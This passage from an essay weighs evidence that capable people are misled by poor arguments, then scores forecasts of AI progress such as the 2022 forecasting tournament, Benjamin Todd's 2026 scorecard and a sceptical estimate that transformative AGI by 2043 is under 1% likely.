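Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results before their own study. The success came from Nurse and Grant (2019), who asked Australians about climate change in *I'll See It When I Believe It*. The count depends on how the effect is defined. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) said they had reproduced it with 746 Western Europeans and questions about immigration, but did not find that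 numerate people were more polarized, and Stagnaro and colleagues counted the study as a failure.

Kahan and Peters suggested that some replications failed because their samples were too small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

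The pattern reversed for gun control, the topic of the original experiment. A politically welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by only 2 points among the more numerate half, though this difference could have been due to chance.

*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) suggests why ability may not matter here. In three studies with 2,799 participants, people more often read gun-control data correctly when they liked the answer, but they often gave bad reasons for it. People don't need to be good with numbers to accept a welcome answer for a bad reason.

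### Spotting bad arguments

The studies of numeracy tested how people read data, but Cegłowski worried about arguments. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) come closer to testing his claim. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate from 1 to 5 how well justified various short arguments were. Fifty of the arguments were fallacies, such as opposing nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. These fifty covered five controversial subjects and were split evenly between the two sides.

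People rated fallacies more highly when they agreed with the conclusion. But people who understood scientific reasoning better rated fallacies lower overall. The correlation was −0.39, which means that differences in scientific reasoning account for about 15% of the differences in the ratings. Marin and colleagues found no sign that more sophisticated thinkers used their skill to defend bad arguments for their own side.

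This counts against the claim that ability makes people easy to mislead with bad arguments, but the arguments in these studies were all very short. A case for or against superintelligence can fill a book, and its author may have spent years removing the obvious mistakes. Alexander could presumably have spotted a one-line fallacy when he was reading Velikovsky. None of the studies tested whether able people are more likely than others to accept a long, careful argument with a hidden flaw.

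They also did not measure how much harm a clever person's mistakes can do to others. If two people are equally biased, the one who writes better will convince more readers. The first step of the trap argument is therefore partly right. Able people can believe false things and defend them well, but there is little evidence that they are more likely than others to be misled.

### The forecasting tournament

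Cegłowski also complained that people who speculate about AI never find out that they are wrong, but many of them now have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions.

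Four of the 38 concerned AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and its results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
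| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters. But they were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 by a factor of at least 30.

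Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individually, neither group did better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow changes.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Some of the forecasts came from a panel he joined in August 2025. The panel also includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

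| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
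| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The length of a task is the time a skilled person would take to do it. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, and most people's were even lower.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd says that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years earlier than the median answer. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

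Company leaders' forecasts came closest, though they were a little too optimistic. Todd says that when the leaders expected something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

He blames his own mistakes partly on not knowing, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last. He often guessed halfway between the new rate of progress and the older, slower one, but the new rate continued. He also thought too much in terms of additions rather than doublings. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, adding the same amount again gives 6%, while doubling again gives 8%. Two periods later, the projections are 10% and 32%.

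Todd picked which forecasts to score, and the misses are not independent, because an unexpected acceleration in AI progress would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* had a less dramatic result. The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

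### Where AI's effects were smaller than expected

People have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Computers did learn to read scans, as he expected, but ten years later the profession is still there. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that faster readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. Hinton had also based his picture of the job on a former student who chose radiology because he didn't like people and who only interpreted scans.

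According to Todd, most forecasters were similarly correct in expecting AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Hanania says in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but AI has not yet transformed the world as some predicted.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than implied by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd thinks *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, with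 events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Their judgements partly conflict, but Todd was looking at the overall pace of events and Naam at messy work inside companies.

### A forecast of less than one per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance of this happening by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

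| Step | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Not for nearly all work, but progress is rapid |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | True in some subjects with quick feedback |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% | Unproven for most work |
| Good, cheap robots become common | 60% | Not yet |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Growing very fast |
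| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | It has not so far |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | It has not so far |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | It has not so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | They have not so far |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | It has not so far |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

The second step now looks much easier in some fields. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI might need years to learn skills that people pick up through trial and error. But The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem only three years after saying they were good at grade-school mathematics. The article adds that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear. AI may learn more slowly in areas such as cancer care, where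 doctors can wait years to find out whether a treatment worked.

Companies are also building computing capacity quickly. *The Korea Times* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest about $760 billion this year. Global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in less than six years, though nobody knows how long the rate can last.

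Yet if both software steps were certain, the estimate would rise only from 0.4% to about 1.7% (0.4% ÷ 60% ÷ 40%). If the third step, which concerns cost, were also certain, the estimate would be about 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, so much of the disagreement is about cost.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated cost by comparing computers with brains. They thought 2023 computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that hardware would improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. That would leave at least a 1,000-fold gap, which AI could close only by needing much less computation than a brain does. They thought this was possible but unlikely. AI's results in mathematics show that existing chips can do some expert work, but not that they can do it cheaply. OpenAI, for example, used thousands of agents on the Navier-Stokes problem.

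The last five steps are hard to judge so far. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risks of war and strict regulation to rise as transformative AGI gets closer, so a few years without either is weak evidence that they were too pessimistic.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result is too low if the steps depend on one another and the probabilities don't fully allow for it. For example, an AI good enough at engineering could help design cheaper chips and better robots, making three of the steps more likely at once. They say they took such links into account, but they doubted that AI would speed up hardware much.

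Their forecast has sixteen years to run and could still turn out to be right. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI that would fall short of their definition. Events have made some of their steps look more likely than they thought, but have not disproved their conclusion. Sanders also had relevant experience, as he worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting contests, including one on existential risk in 2022.

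### What people can test now

When Cegłowski compared worrying about AI to string theory in 2016, people had few ways to test their ideas about advanced AI. Now they can discover their mistakes. Todd found that his forecasts were too low and changed how he made them. The group behind *AI 2027* regularly revises its predictions as new measurements arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. People will be able to see whether this happens when the group expects.

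People can also begin to test whether AI speeds up its own development, which they could only argue about in 2016. *The Korea Times* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers add to its software. The speedup also depends on how much of their time the engineers spent writing code. If they spent half their time on it and AI instantly did 80% of that part, the whole job would still take 60% as long as before, so they would work about 1.7 times as fast, not five times. To measure the effect, researchers would have to time whole projects.

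*The Korea Times* expects such bottlenecks to limit AI in the physical world too. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. About 80% of the money went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium. This suggests that a superintelligence would also need a lot of equipment, but it doesn't show how much it could get or how quickly.

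Researchers can now experiment on the motives of existing models, as Anthropic did with the models that graded transcripts, and can change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. But they have no superintelligence to study, so Cegłowski's complaint still applies to claims about whether people could control or understand one.

Knowing how fast AI is improving doesn't answer those questions either. Two people could agree about every future benchmark score and disagree about whether the resulting machines would be dangerous. AI's mathematical results came decades earlier than researchers expected, but we can't infer from that whether people will eventually understand the proofs.

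The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament participants' short-term forecasts were and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts put it at 9%.
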